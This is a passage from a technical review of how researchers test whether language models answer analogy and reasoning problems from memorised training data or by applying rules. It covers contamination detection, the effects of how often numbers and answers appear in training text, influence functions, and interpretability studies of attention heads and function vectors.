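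An exact search also fails when someone has changed the words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it did much worse than a competing method, because each new name broke the match. The problem is more serious for stored templates, since a search for "stone cloud stone" will never find "day by day", though both have the form A B A. According to research reviewed in *Beyond the Black Box*, models can also piece together a memory from passages that only partly overlap.

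Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched training data for "semantic duplicates", texts that pose or solve essentially the same problem as a test item in different words. For example, one test item asks for a program that flattens a list of lists. The training data contained a program that does this by a different method and shares almost no wording with the test item.

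The researchers searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for duplicates of test items, covering all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the text from the first stage. They converted test items and training texts into vectors, found the training texts closest to each item, and used another language model to judge whether they were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of a set of competition programming problems. Developers' usual filters, most of which look for shared strings of words, each removed at most 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

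They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers have since corrected this. ZebraLogic consists of puzzles in which a solver works out from clues who lives in which house, so it's closer to relational reasoning than the programming tests are.

To measure the effect of such duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, so the model had learned more than individual answers. But its score on a different set of detective stories did not improve, and training on texts that were merely similar to the MuSR problems had almost no effect.

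The researchers call this shallow generalisation, which is what one would expect from a learned template. However, the evidence that the generalisation is shallow is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories throughout, so the stories may have been too hard to reveal a modest improvement.

The researchers estimated the natural rate of duplicates at 4 in 10,000 training items. Even at that rate, accuracy on the other half of MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points. They did not derive the estimate from MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo's data.

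### Testing a model without its training text

Researchers often have access to a model but not to its training text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) showed that the order of a test's questions can reveal whether a model has seen the test. The order in a published file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, whereas a model that has memorised the file should.

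The simplest version of the test shuffles the questions *m* times and counts how many of the shuffled files, *k*, the model finds more probable than the original:

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

If the original order is more probable than all 99 shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/100. A model not trained on the file would produce this result only once in a hundred tests. A second version of the test cuts the file into pieces and compares orders within each piece, which can give much stronger evidence for the same amount of computation.

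Oren and colleagues tested the method by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The method clearly detected the sets that appeared ten times or more, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. They also found little sign of contamination in four public models. False alarms are rare, but the method can miss a test set that appears only once or in a different order. It also can't detect task contamination, because solved puzzles scattered across the web have no common order.

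*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) presents CoDeC, a method that responds to both kinds of contamination. CoDeC tests whether putting an example from a dataset in the prompt raises or lowers the probability the model assigns to other items in that dataset. The example helps a model that was not trained on such material, because it reveals the style, vocabulary and layout. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the example tends to disrupt its recall of the next item.

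The method has three steps:

1. Measure the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of an item.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and measure again.
3. Repeat this for every item and calculate the share whose log probability fell.

Suppose researchers test two models on a file of five letter-string problems. These figures are invented:

| Problem | Model A, alone | Model A, after another problem | Model B, alone | Model B, after another problem |
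|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 4 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −1.1 |

Numbers closer to zero mean higher probability. For model A, only problem 2 became less probable, so the score is 1/5, or 20%. For model B, all five did, so the score is 100%. Model B has probably trained on these problems or very similar ones. Only the direction of each change counts, so B's higher starting probabilities don't affect its score. A real test would need at least 100 items to give a stable result.

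Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with known training data. It scored a dataset the model had trained on higher than one it hadn't in 99.9% of comparisons, while three older methods did so in 76% to 90%. They treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of it. An unseen dataset can score as high as 60% if its items are so varied that seeing one doesn't help the model predict the next.

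After the researchers fine-tuned a model on some questions from the MMLU exam, CoDeC also gave high scores for MMLU questions the model had not seen. A high score therefore shows that a model is very familiar with a type of material, but not whether it has seen the test items. This familiarity matters to the dispute over reasoning because task contamination produces it.

CoDeC has two weaknesses that could affect tests of analogy. A dataset of nearly identical items gets a low score even if the model trained on it, and puzzles that a program generates from a few rules may be similar enough for this to happen. A model can also get a high score for reasons unrelated to whether it trained on the dataset. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because, after heavy training for chat and reasoning, it tended to end the text and start a reply.

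Among more than 40 recent models, most scored well below the level that suggests contamination, and the largest generally had very low scores. Zawalski and colleagues infer that larger models rely less on memorisation. This seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models memorise more, but a model can store a text without relying on it. The large and small models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the cause of the lower scores.

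### Correcting a contaminated score

Researchers who know that a model was trained on part of a test still need to estimate how much this raised its score. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers add some randomly chosen test items to the training data, repeated a known number of times. Developers can then compare the model's responses to items it was certainly trained on with its responses to items it was not, and use the difference to estimate the probability that it was trained on any other item.

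One of their methods gives each answer a corrected value:

corrected value = P(seen) × P(right if unseen) + (1 − P(seen)) × actual result

Suppose the model answered a question correctly, which would normally score 1. If there is an 80% chance that it had seen the question, and a 40% chance that it would have been right without having seen it, the answer scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52 instead. The 40% comes from another model's estimate of how hard the question is. The corrected score is the average over all the questions.

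Wei, Li and colleagues tested this on a pair of models that differed only in whether the training data included extra test items. Ten added items were enough to calibrate the estimate of what the model had seen. But the estimates were hardly better than guessing for items that appeared once in training, and nearly perfect only for those that appeared at least 64 times.

By design, the method does not correct for task contamination. If training on some items improves answers to others, Wei, Li and colleagues count that as generalisation, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues might call it shallow. Which view is right depends on the claim being tested. Practice on similar problems undermines the claim that a model's ability to solve analogies emerged without direct training, but not the claim that the model has that ability.

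| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search (infini-gram, OLMoTrace) | The full training text | Reworded items and templates with new words |
| Search by meaning | The training text and a model to judge matches | Duplicates outside the part searched |
| Order test | Token probabilities and a published file | Single copies, reordered copies and task contamination |
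| CoDeC | Token probabilities and a set of similar items | Datasets of nearly identical items |
| Spiking | Control over the training data | Items seen only once or twice, and task contamination |

### Common numbers and probable answers

A model may do better on a problem whose parts are common in its training data, even if the problem itself never appears there. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this with arithmetic in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and compared the counts with the accuracy of GPT-J, a model trained on the Pile. Their "performance gap" is the model's accuracy on the most common tenth of the numbers minus its accuracy on the least common tenth.

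With two demonstrations, GPT-J solved 35.9% of multiplication problems, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with numbers that were common in the training data than on problems with rare ones. For addition, it solved 88.2%, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

Another version of the task is closer to rule induction. The researchers replaced the word "times" or "plus" with the symbol #, so GPT-J had to infer the operation from the demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, it solved only 11.0% of the multiplication problems and 26.2% of the addition problems, and the gaps in accuracy between common and rare numbers were almost 40 points for both operations. The gaps were smaller with fewer demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore helped mostly with common numbers, which is hard to explain if GPT-J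 had inferred a rule that works equally well on any number.

Part of the gap may have nothing to do with memory. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. But difficulty can't explain every difference. GPT-J was more than 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23. But frequency hardly mattered when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. It was nearly perfect at this after eight demonstrations, so it seems to have used a simple rule that worked for both common and less common numbers.

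McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked at the probability of the whole answer. They argue that a model trained to predict text will favour probable text even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable series of words. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones.

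The frequency of the task also affects accuracy. Ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places are over 100 times more common in internet text than ciphers that shift by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-letter cipher, but when given the 12-letter version, it produced a fluent, unrelated sentence about not being ready for the apocalypse. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but gave a wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

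McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of these tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, and usually did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

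When the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking o1 to sort words that all began with the same letter, it again did better on the common version (alphabetical order) than on the rare one (reverse order). It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from words' second letters than from their first letters, though it was almost always right on both. Reasoning training apparently weakened the effects of frequency without removing them. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

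*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appears in the training text, the more likely a model is to recall it. This is unsurprising, because a model can't work out a fact such as the year a library opened by applying a rule. Ciphers and arithmetic do have rules, so the question is whether a frequency effect on those tasks shows that the model isn't using them.

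It doesn't, because a solver can use a rule and still be influenced by what is familiar. People solve anagrams more easily when the answer is a common word, although rearranging letters works the same way for any word. A simple calculation shows how this could happen in a model. Suppose it applies a cipher's rule imperfectly, so that its working favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1. Suppose it also takes into account how common each word is:

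| How common the wrong word is | Odds in favour of the right word | Chance of choosing the right word |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as common as the right word | 20 ÷ 2 = 10 | 91% |
| 100 times as common | 20 ÷ 100 = 0.2 | 17% |

The model uses the rule equally well in both cases, but its accuracy falls from 91% to 17%. A low score on improbable answers can therefore result from weighing two sources of information. GPT-4's 53% accuracy on improbable reversals is good evidence that it uses a rule, since a model that only recalled familiar sentences would hardly ever write an improbable series of words in the right order.

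Frequency effects count against the claim that a model is applying a rule that ignores content completely. They also make high scores less informative on familiar material, including word analogies that a solver could complete by association.

### Which documents shape an answer

Counts of numbers and sentences can't identify the documents that taught a model to produce an answer. In principle, researchers could remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. As this is impossible for millions of documents, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions, which estimate the result without retraining:

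influence of document x = ∇log p(answer) · (−H⁻¹ ∇L(x))

The part in brackets estimates how the model's weights would change if training gave document x slightly more importance. L(x) is the model's loss on the document, ∇L(x) is its gradient, and H describes how the total loss curves as the weights change. ∇log p(answer) measures how sensitive the answer's log probability is to each weight.

In a model with just two weights, the answer's sensitivities might be (3, 1). If document A would change the weights by (0.2, 0), its influence is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.6, which would make the answer about 1.8 times as probable. If document B would change them by (0, −0.1), its influence is −0.1, which would make the answer slightly less probable. Ruis and colleagues did this calculation, with many approximations, for models with 7 and 35 billion weights from the company Cohere.

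The researchers ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The other half required simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or solving an equation for x. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers chose problem types that a model could solve at least 80% of the time.

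| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Times the answer to a mathematics question appeared there | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions (of 20) with a method for finding slopes in the 100 most influential documents | 16 | 20 |

For mathematics questions, the influential documents often showed a procedure, such as a program that calculates (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answered the mathematics questions by applying procedures learned from many documents, not by retrieving the answers.

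Looking alike did not seem to be the only reason the slope questions shared influential documents. Questions with similar wording that needed no reasoning mostly did not show the same overlap, although the format of the written steps seemed to explain some of the overlap.

The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem from the table. For arithmetic, the researchers found steps of the solution in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of 20 questions, so the models had apparently seen those steps without relying on them much. But for slopes and equations together they found only three such steps, and answers that hardly appear in the documents can't rank highly among them.

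The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, containing 2.5 billion tokens. If the models had relied on a few rare documents for mathematics, the sample would probably have missed them. Ruis and colleagues think such reliance is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant and the problems were so simple.

These results count against stored items, one of the four explanations of a right answer. They don't distinguish between a template and a rule, because a formula for slopes with four places for numbers could be either. The documents that influenced one type of mathematics problem also generally didn't influence the others. That looks more like a collection of separate procedures than a general ability to reason, although a general ability might not show up in this kind of ranking.

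Code was especially influential. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data overall. This is consistent with Webb and colleagues' suggestion that training on code helped GPT-3 solve digit matrices. But the method has a serious gap for studying analogies, because it ignores changes to the attention heads, which may be essential for applying a relation from one set of items to another.

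Ruis and colleagues left inductive reasoning for future work. A search for studies published up to December 2026 found none that fills this gap or traces a model's answers to analogy problems back to its training text. Such a study looks feasible with an open model like Olmo 3. Researchers could count solved letter-string puzzles and other texts with the same patterns, then test whether the model does best on the transformations that appear most often.

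### Models with secret training data

None of these methods lets outsiders determine what the leading models have memorised. The developers do not publish the training text, which rules out searches, frequency counts and influence functions, and only they can spike the training data. The order test and CoDeC need token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. Researchers can estimate these probabilities by giving a model the same prompt many times, but the results are less reliable.

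Claims that a leading model solved an analogy by recall, or could not have done so, usually rest on indirect evidence such as counterfactual variants or hidden test sets. Even a new test can leak into the training data. Li and Flanigan found unexpectedly high GPT-3 scores on a dataset released after the models' training text was collected. The dataset's creators had tested it on GPT-3 before publishing it, and OpenAI may have used their queries for training. New analogy problems sent to a commercial model could leak the same way.

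Open models are an imperfect substitute because a leading model could have been trained on many more worked puzzles than Olmo 3, and its developers may have filtered them more or less carefully. A developer could spike its data and publish corrected scores without releasing the training text, but outsiders would have to trust its account of what it had added.

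## Internal mechanisms of trained models

A developer can keep a model's training text private and still publish its weights, as Meta does with its Llama models. Anyone with the weights can run the model, record its internal activations and change them. Researchers can therefore test more directly whether an answer depends on the particular words in a prompt or on how those words relate to each other.

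### Copying activations between prompts

In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. What the result means depends on the choice of prompts. Yang and colleagues used pairs of this kind (the words here are only an illustration):

| | ABA prompt | ABB prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | lamp river lamp | river lamp lamp |
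| Line 2 | stone cloud stone | cloud stone stone |
| Line 3 | fork window ? | window fork ? |

The right answer to both prompts is "fork", and the complete lines end with the same words, "lamp" and "stone". But the last word of each line repeats the first word in the ABA prompt and the second word in the ABB prompt.

Suppose a researcher copies the activations at the end of lines 1 and 2 from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If these activations represent only the words "lamp" and "stone", nothing should change. If they represent the words' roles, the model should treat the ABA prompt as if it followed the ABB rule and become more likely to answer "window". Copying the answer along with the activations could not explain this shift, because "window" is not the answer to either original prompt.

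Yang and colleagues measured the effect with logits, the numbers a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

score = (logit of "window" − logit of "fork") after patching − (the same difference) before patching

If "fork" leads "window" by 3 before patching and by 1 afterwards, the score is 2. A score of s means that patching multiplied the odds of "window" against "fork" by e^s, or about 7.4 in this case. A positive score shows a shift towards the other rule's answer, but the model may still choose the original answer, as it would here.

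The researchers also copied activations in the opposite direction, from ABA to ABB, and averaged the results. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that a head merely favours the latest word. At the end of the prompt, such a head would lower the score in one direction and raise it in the other, so its effects would roughly cancel.

A different pair of prompts tests whether activations represent the word itself. Both prompts follow the ABA rule, but one ends with "fork window ?" and the other with "window fork ?". The missing word has the same role in both, so copying activations from one prompt to the other should change the answer only if they represent the word.

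### Induction heads and function vectors

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues had already described induction heads, which are attention heads that help models learn from a prompt. An induction head continues a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. After "Zorbin Hale left. Zorbin", for example, it makes "Hale" more likely. It relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records at each position which token came before it. The record at "Hale" is "Zorbin", so the induction head matches the current "Zorbin" with that record and copies "Hale".

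Induction heads also work on random tokens, so they do more than recall phrases from the training text. Each head applies a simple rule to any tokens, but the rule works only if the current token appeared earlier in the context and the token that followed it then is also the right continuation now.

ABA puzzles don't meet this condition. Yang and colleagues put a caret after each of the first two words in a line, so the last line of the example would read "fork ^ window ^". In the ABA prompt, the words after earlier carets are "river", "lamp", "cloud", "stone" and "window", not "fork", so an induction head that matches single tokens would copy a wrong word.

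Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might also match more abstract patterns. Yang and colleagues found little sign of this in Llama-3.1 70B. A head's effect on the predicted role in ABA and ABB puzzles had a correlation of only 0.11 with how strongly it behaved like an induction head on a repeated random sequence.

Function vectors, which Todd and colleagues described in a 2024 paper, come closer to representing an abstract task. Researchers construct one in four steps:

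1. Run the model on intact demonstrations, such as hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?, and record each head's average output at the end of the prompt.
2. Run it on scrambled demonstrations, such as house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?
3. Insert one head's recorded output into the scrambled run and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. Repeat this for every head.
4. Add together the recorded outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

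The resulting vector can replace the demonstrations. When researchers add the antonym vector to a model's activations for the prompt "fast:", the model outputs "slow". *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found that antonym vectors worked without demonstrations about 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 58% in the 70B version.

A function vector must represent something about the task, because it works on words that were not in the demonstrations. But the model learned in training that "slow" is the opposite of "fast", so the vector may only select a stored ability. This would be task recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense. ABA puzzles with random words are a better test of abstraction, because the model has no stored link between "fork" and "window".

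### From words to roles and back

According to Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1 70B solves these puzzles with three kinds of attention head, in early, middle and late layers.

**Symbol abstraction heads** turn words into roles. At the end of "lamp river lamp", such a head compares the last word with the earlier ones and matches it to the first. It outputs the position of the match instead of the word, so its output means roughly "same as the first word".

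**Symbolic induction heads** continue the pattern of roles. At the end of the prompt, they take the roles of the last words in the complete lines and predict the same role for the missing word.

**Retrieval heads** turn the predicted role back into a word. They find "fork", the word that has this role in the incomplete line, and copy it.

The patching results fit this account. Copying activations from the prompt with the other rule had an effect in early layers at the ends of the complete lines and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Copying them from the prompt with swapped words had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt.

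Single heads had modest effects. In the tests of roles, scores reached about 1.5 for a whole layer at one position but only about 0.5 for any one symbol abstraction head. A score of 0.5 multiplies the odds of "window" by about 1.6, so no single head determines which rule the model follows.

The heads also attended to the expected words. From the last word of a complete line, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first word in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. Retrieval heads attended to the first or second word of the incomplete line, depending on the rule.

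Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads' outputs represent roles or words by comparing the outputs across prompts in which the same word had different roles and different words had the same role. The outputs should be similar whenever the roles match if they represent roles, and whenever the words match if they represent words. The table shows how well each prediction correlated with the actual similarities.

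| Type of head | Layers | Prediction based on roles | Prediction based on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Late | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads' outputs mostly reflected roles but retained some information about the words. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to identify the role from these outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different words. It was more than 98% accurate, and did about as well on the symbolic induction heads' outputs. So part of each output must represent the role in much the same way whatever the word is. The patching results suggest that the model uses this information, which a classifier alone can't show.

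Finally, the researchers switched off heads, starting with those that had the highest patching scores. For each of the three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. So the model needs the high-scoring heads to solve the puzzle, although it may need them for other tasks too.

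These results are strong evidence against the model relying on a stored item or a word statistic. A stored template with open slots is harder to rule out. The model might have learned "repeat the first item" and "repeat the second item" in training and now use the complete lines to choose between them.

Symbolic induction heads also seem to rely on a regular layout. Yang and colleagues used four-word patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, to examine how these heads find the relevant words in earlier lines. The heads' queries and keys mainly represented a word's position within its line, so an extra word in one line might make them attend to the wrong place. The main experiments did not test this, because all the lines had the same length.

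### What the demonstrations add

The same symbolic induction heads appear to produce function vectors. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86, across all heads in Llama-3.1 70B, between a head's effect on the predicted role and its contribution to a function vector. The function vector in an ABA puzzle may therefore represent the role of the missing word.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* examined how the three stages change as a prompt gains demonstrations. In three families of models, the stages were already detectable and functional well before the models became accurate. The causal effect of individual heads grew by up to eight times between one demonstration and ten.

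Wessel also copied activations between prompts with different numbers of demonstrations. This raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no demonstrations, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. According to a version of the abstract under another title, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, activations copied from the symbolic induction stage worked even when the two prompts shared no tokens.

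These results suggest that demonstrations mostly strengthen a mechanism that training already built. That supports the view that in-context learning selects a stored rule, at least for simple patterns such as ABA. But the model still has to apply the rule to new words, and Wessel found that adding a function vector helped only if the retrieval stage was intact.

### Other models and other relations

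Yang and colleagues tested 13 models. The nine from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families solved nearly all the ABA and ABB puzzles when given ten demonstrations, and they had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA puzzles and none for ABB, although some of their heads passed the tests for the other two stages.

This is only weak evidence that the mechanism requires a large model. The largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights, while the smallest Gemma-2 model, which succeeded, has about 2 billion. Gemma-2 is also about five years newer, so its training may explain the difference better than its size. Yang and colleagues allow that either a larger model or more training data could explain it.

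They also looked for the three stages in Llama-3.1 70B when it solved letter strings and word analogies. Each prompt had two complete examples:

| Relation | Examples | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | i j k → i j l; b c d → b c e; w x y → ? | w x z | 99.2% |
| Previous letter | j k l → i k l; c d e → b d e; x y z → ? | w y z | 82.0% |
| Antonym | rich : poor; fearful : brave; energetic : ? | idle | 88.4% |
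| Synonym | impoverished : poor; courageous : brave; lazy : ? | idle | 77.0% |

For the word analogies, the model was scored as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the answer to the other relation. In the antonym example, "idle" only had to be more probable than "active", so guessing would score 50%.

The three kinds of head appeared in the same order on both tasks, but the individual heads often differed. Symbolic induction heads that mattered for ABA puzzles also tended to matter for ABB puzzles (correlation 0.54). For synonyms and antonyms, the correlation was −0.63, so heads with large effects on one relation tended to have small or opposite effects on the other. Correlations between tasks were generally low to moderate. The model seems to follow similar steps for different relations but carry them out with partly different heads.

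Unlike ABA puzzles, letter strings also require the model to produce a letter that the target does not contain, such as z when w x y becomes w x z. Yang and colleagues found that multilayer perceptrons affected the answer mainly after the retrieval heads had begun to work. They infer that the model first retrieves y and then converts it into the next letter.

The conversion from y to z could be a memorised fact about the alphabet. If so, a single answer would depend on both a general mechanism for handling roles and recall of a familiar sequence. This might help explain why models solve ordinary letter strings but often fail with unfamiliar alphabets, where the roles would still apply but the stored sequence would give the wrong letter.

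### The same relation in a different layout

Yang and colleagues changed the words in their ABA prompts but kept the layout. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the activations that drive a model's answer stay the same when the layout changes. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 and seven relations, including antonyms, categories, and causes and effects. For each relation, they wrote three kinds of prompts: English word pairs, word pairs that used another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

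Function vectors do not represent only the relation. The vectors for one relation in the open-ended and multiple-choice layouts were nearly at right angles, meaning they had almost nothing in common. Vectors for different relations in the same type of layout were very similar.

Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs grouped prompts by relation rather than by layout. They called the sum of those heads' outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors came almost entirely from different heads. The top 20 heads for each type of vector had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

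One test prompt mixed English antonym pairs with English–French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers added antonym vectors from each layout and recorded which token gained the most probability:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
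| English word pairs | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of *sucré* (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors carried over the language or punctuation of their source prompts along with the relation. The concept vectors favoured the English antonym each time, but they usually had smaller effects than function vectors and were ineffective without demonstrations. Activation patching also did not identify their attention heads as important. So the models had fairly abstract representations of relations but seemed to rely mainly on more specific ones to produce answers.

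This complicates Yang and colleagues' account, because their symbolic induction heads are nearly the same heads that produce function vectors. These heads might represent "same as the first word, in this layout" rather than a role that applies in any layout, which would make them closer to a stored template.

However, Opiełka and colleagues did not test ABA puzzles, so the objection is only a possibility. They also found that the same function vector heads had the largest effects when activations came from a prompt in another layout. Some information must therefore carry over between layouts, even though the vectors look very different.

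### "Antonym" but not "next"

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 had fairly stable representations of "antonym" and "category" but not of "previous" and "next". They measured how closely each attention head's outputs grouped by relation, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best head scored 0.75 for the verbal relations, while no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next".

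The model could still answer many of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B was right 98% of the time when it had to name the previous or next item in a familiar list, such as the day after Monday. It was right 62% of the time on problems like this one, where the answer is the last letter before the asterisk:

. a c . \* b . d → c

The researchers conclude that the model uses different methods for different kinds of "next", and that this limits how well it generalises. They also gave the 70B model Lewis and Mitchell's letter-string problems, with one example and 20 prompts per alphabet. Its accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet, 10% when two letters had moved, 0% when ten or more had moved, and 15% with symbols.

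The same model solved 99.2% of Yang and colleagues' next-letter problems, which gave two examples instead of one and used only the ordinary alphabet. Activations that work well in one type of prompt the model solves may therefore be weak evidence of how it handles the same relation in other prompts.

The representation of "next" may also be missing because the tasks arguably involve two different relations that share an English word. Antonyms remain antonyms in a multiple-choice question, but "the day after Monday" depends on a remembered order, while "the first letter after the asterisk" depends on positions in the prompt. A person might use different methods for these too. Opiełka and colleagues also searched only for linear representations, and acknowledge that the model could represent "next" in a form their method can't detect.

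### Relations that do not reach the answer

A model can represent the right relation and still give the wrong answer. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using word analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", where the answer is George Orwell.

Lee and colleagues first removed analogy problems that a model might fail for lack of knowledge. If a model couldn't complete "The author of *1984* is", its failure on the analogy wouldn't be evidence about its reasoning. They also removed problems that a model could solve without the first pair, since "*1984* is to" might be enough to suggest George Orwell. They then sampled 500 problems that each model got right and 500 that it got wrong.

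To find out which words mattered, they blocked the end of the prompt from attending to earlier positions. Blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. They then used the model to translate its own activations at these positions into words. Facts about Austen and *1984* were present whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but the relation "author of" was missing much more often when the model had failed.

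For three relations, including "author of", the researchers replaced the first pair in each failed problem with a pair from a problem the model had solved. If the model still failed, they copied activations from the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which links the two halves of the analogy.

| Failures corrected | Llama-2-13B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 32.3% | 38.4% | 35.6% |
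| By patching, among those that remained | 25.9% | 38.1% | 30.5% |
| In total | 49.8% | 61.9% | 55.3% |

Patching corrected some failures using activations copied from the model's own processing of the same prompt, so the model already had information that could lead to the right answer. That information had not reached the later words in a usable form. The percentages are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever combination of layers worked best.

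These results weaken the common inference that a wrong answer means the model failed to represent the relation. Lee and colleagues contrast the models with people, who usually apply a relation easily once they have identified it. A model that identifies relations but applies them unreliably has only part of the ability that analogy requires.

### What "symbolic" means here

Yang and colleagues call the mechanism in Llama "symbolic" because it has two properties. The first is invariance, which means that the representation of a role stays the same whatever word fills it. The second is indirection, which means that the role points to a word stored elsewhere, so the model can first predict "same as the first word" and then retrieve "fork". They also assume that the model can track which word has which role. Earlier research supports this assumption, but their experiments do not test it separately.

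A conventional computer program meets both conditions exactly. If a program stores "fork" in a variable called A, the variable itself does not depend on the word. Llama's symbol abstraction heads are only partly invariant, because their outputs contain traces of the words as well as a more abstract representation of the role. Opiełka and colleagues argue that concept vectors, unlike function vectors, meet both conditions. Since function vectors drive the answers, this would make the part of the mechanism that produces them less symbolic than Yang and colleagues suggest.

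Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis to separate two claims that are easy to confuse. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach its answer. Marr's third level, implementation, describes the system's physical parts.

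For the ABA puzzle, "repeat the first word" correctly describes, at the computational level, any system that always gives the right answer. The claim that the system has an internal variable for the first word is about the algorithmic level and needs separate evidence, which Yang and colleagues' patching experiments provide.

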